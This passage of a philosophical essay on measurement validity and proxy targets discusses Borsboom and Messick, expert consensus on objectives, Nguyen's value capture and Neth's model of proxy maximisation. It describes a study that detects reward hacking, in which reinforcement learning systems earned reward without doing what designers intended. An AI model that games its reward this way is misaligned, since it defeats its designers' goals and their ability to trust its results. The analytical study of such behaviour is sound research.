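Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden defended a much narrower view in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. A thermometer is valid for temperature because changes in temperature change its reading. On this view, whether anyone should use the thermometer, and what for, may be very important but isn't a question about validity.

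On either view, the hospital's risk score can be criticised as a measure of need, because unequal access to care affected it as well as illness. The views differ when the measurement is good. Suppose the hospital measured need perfectly and gave every place in its programme to the patients in greatest need, although less sick patients would have gained more. Borsboom and his co-authors would still consider the measure valid and attribute any mistake to the hospital's policy, while Messick would consider a validation incomplete if it ignored the policy's effects.

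On either view, evidence about those effects can't show that the target is right. A trial can estimate how much each group of patients gains, but it can't determine whether a place should go to the person who needs it most or the person who would gain most from it. Messick's approach includes the value premise in the validation report, so readers can at least see it and object. Borsboom's approach leaves it out, which keeps "valid" from sounding like a recommendation but makes it easier for a test's developers to say that someone else is responsible for how the test is used.

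The distinction between proxy assessment and objective assessment is similar to Borsboom's. It helps in deciding what a given dataset can show, but it doesn't justify doing only proxy assessment.

### Fixing a target by consensus

Researchers who know that their target is open to dispute sometimes ask a group of experts to agree on one. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) describe an unusually explicit procedure in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They wanted to detect when systems trained in games and simulations earned reward without doing what their designers intended, so they first had to state the intended behavior for each of 15 environments.

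Three reinforcement learning researchers and two people from industry each proposed a "true objective" for every environment. They then rated the proposals for relevance from 1 to 5 over three rounds. This followed a modified Delphi process, in which experts give their judgements separately and reconsider them between rounds. A proposal needed a rating of at least 4 from at least four of the five experts (80%), and the ratings also had to agree well beyond chance (a kappa above 0.7). For the simulated applications, the experts played the parts of users, developers and business managers to look for conflicts.

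The resulting objectives included completing Atari games and using energy efficiently in simulated walking and running robots. For a business, the study treats the conversion rate (such as the share of visitors who buy something) as the objective and the share who click as the proxy.

These choices are sensible, but some people would make different ones. Someone designing a rescue robot might want speed and accept the wasted energy. A customer who regrets a purchase is unlikely to regard the conversion rate as a shop's true objective, and a regulator might treat it as a poor proxy for whether customers are well served. The study's headline figures depend on such choices. Experts judged that 21.3% of 2,156 training episodes involved reward hacking, but some episodes could have been classified differently if the robots' objective had been speed.

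High agreement shows only that the experts gave similar ratings, not that the target is right. Five people with similar training may agree because they share an assumption, much as AI judges can agree because they share an error. Researchers can detect the judges' error by checking their answers against known facts, but there may be no fact they could use to detect a poor choice of objective. The role-playing could reveal that users and managers want different things, but an expert who imagines being a user can't consent on users' behalf.

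Agreement on a target is a stronger reason to think it right when the people who agree are entitled to choose it. If the members of a walking club vote to prefer scenic routes to fast ones, scenic routes are the right target for the club, and an outside expert who prefers speed isn't in a position to correct them. This conclusion depends on the premise that the members ought to choose their own routes. The vote would settle much less if the routes crossed somebody's garden, because the owner would also be entitled to a say.

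The study also shows a more modest use for consensus. When a panel fixes the target before training begins, the researchers can't pick one afterwards to suit their results, and other people can see exactly what they are agreeing or disagreeing with. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs a well-defined objective, and that this limits its use where people contest the objective.

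### When the metric changes the target

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries that metrics can change the target itself. *Value Capture* (2024) describes people with rich, subtle or still-developing values who enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. The number gradually comes to dominate their thinking. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps. Students who might once have compared law schools by the kind of lawyer they wanted to become aim for the highest-ranked school that will admit them.

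Nguyen objects to more than inaccuracy. Institutions design metrics so that many people can compare results across different settings, which means leaving out whatever is particular to one person's life. Someone who adopts such a metric as a goal lets the institution decide part of what matters to them.

A proxy can appear to improve because people's idea of the target has shifted toward it. Suppose a university department wants to produce significant research and begins to count its papers. Ten years later, it publishes many versions of the same few ideas, and its members now think a successful researcher is someone with a long list of publications. If we ask them for their target now, the number of papers will track it closely, but it will diverge widely from the target they stated ten years ago.

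If we record the target at the start, we can tell that it has moved, but not whether the move was bad. People also learn what they care about by measuring things. A man who starts counting his steps to lose weight might discover that he loves walking, and few people would call that a corruption of his values. To distinguish this kind of learning from corruption, we need a view about which changes of value are improvements, and we can't get that from comparing scores.

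Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong when people replace complex values with simple metrics, but replies that proxies also have advantages and are not always worse than the alternatives. To find out when proxies do harm, he uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world has several features and the proxy leaves some out.

Consider a simple case with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below zero. The target is x + y, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The target is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If people can only measure happiness and they maximize it, x rises to about 4.25 and y falls to zero, so the total is only about 4.25.

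Whether this counts as a failure depends on the starting point. A world that starts with 3 of each loses 1.75 from its total of 6, but one that starts with 2 of each gains 0.25 on its total of 4, so maximising happiness alone is still better than doing nothing. And if working out and measuring the full target would reduce the total by more than 2.4, the difference between 6.64 and 4.25, people would do better to maximise the proxy.

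Still, Neth mostly argues against maximising proxies. If increasing any feature uses up resources, complete maximisation drives every feature that the proxy omits to its minimum. This leaves the world worse off than at the start if losing at least one of those features entirely would outweigh any gain elsewhere. He finds this condition plausible in many real cases. But the result concerns complete maximisation and doesn't establish how soon the harm begins, so he allows that using a proxy may be fine if people don't optimise it too strongly.

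The model also takes the target as given, and changing the target can reverse the conclusion. Suppose happiness counts three times as much as beauty. The world that starts with 3 of each now has a total of 12, and maximising happiness raises it to 12.74. Any weight on happiness above about 2.4 times the weight on beauty reverses the conclusion. The model's states and measurements are all unchanged, and nothing in the model determines what the weight should be. Neth's condition doesn't require exact weights, but people do have to judge that the present mix is better than any world without beauty.

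His most practical suggestion is to pursue the proxy, watch whether things are getting worse overall, and stop if they are. He admits that this is hard when harm is delayed or has other causes. Nguyen's worry adds another difficulty, because the metric may have changed the values of the person who has to notice the harm. A department that has come to believe in publication counts will look at its growing list of papers and see no reason to stop.
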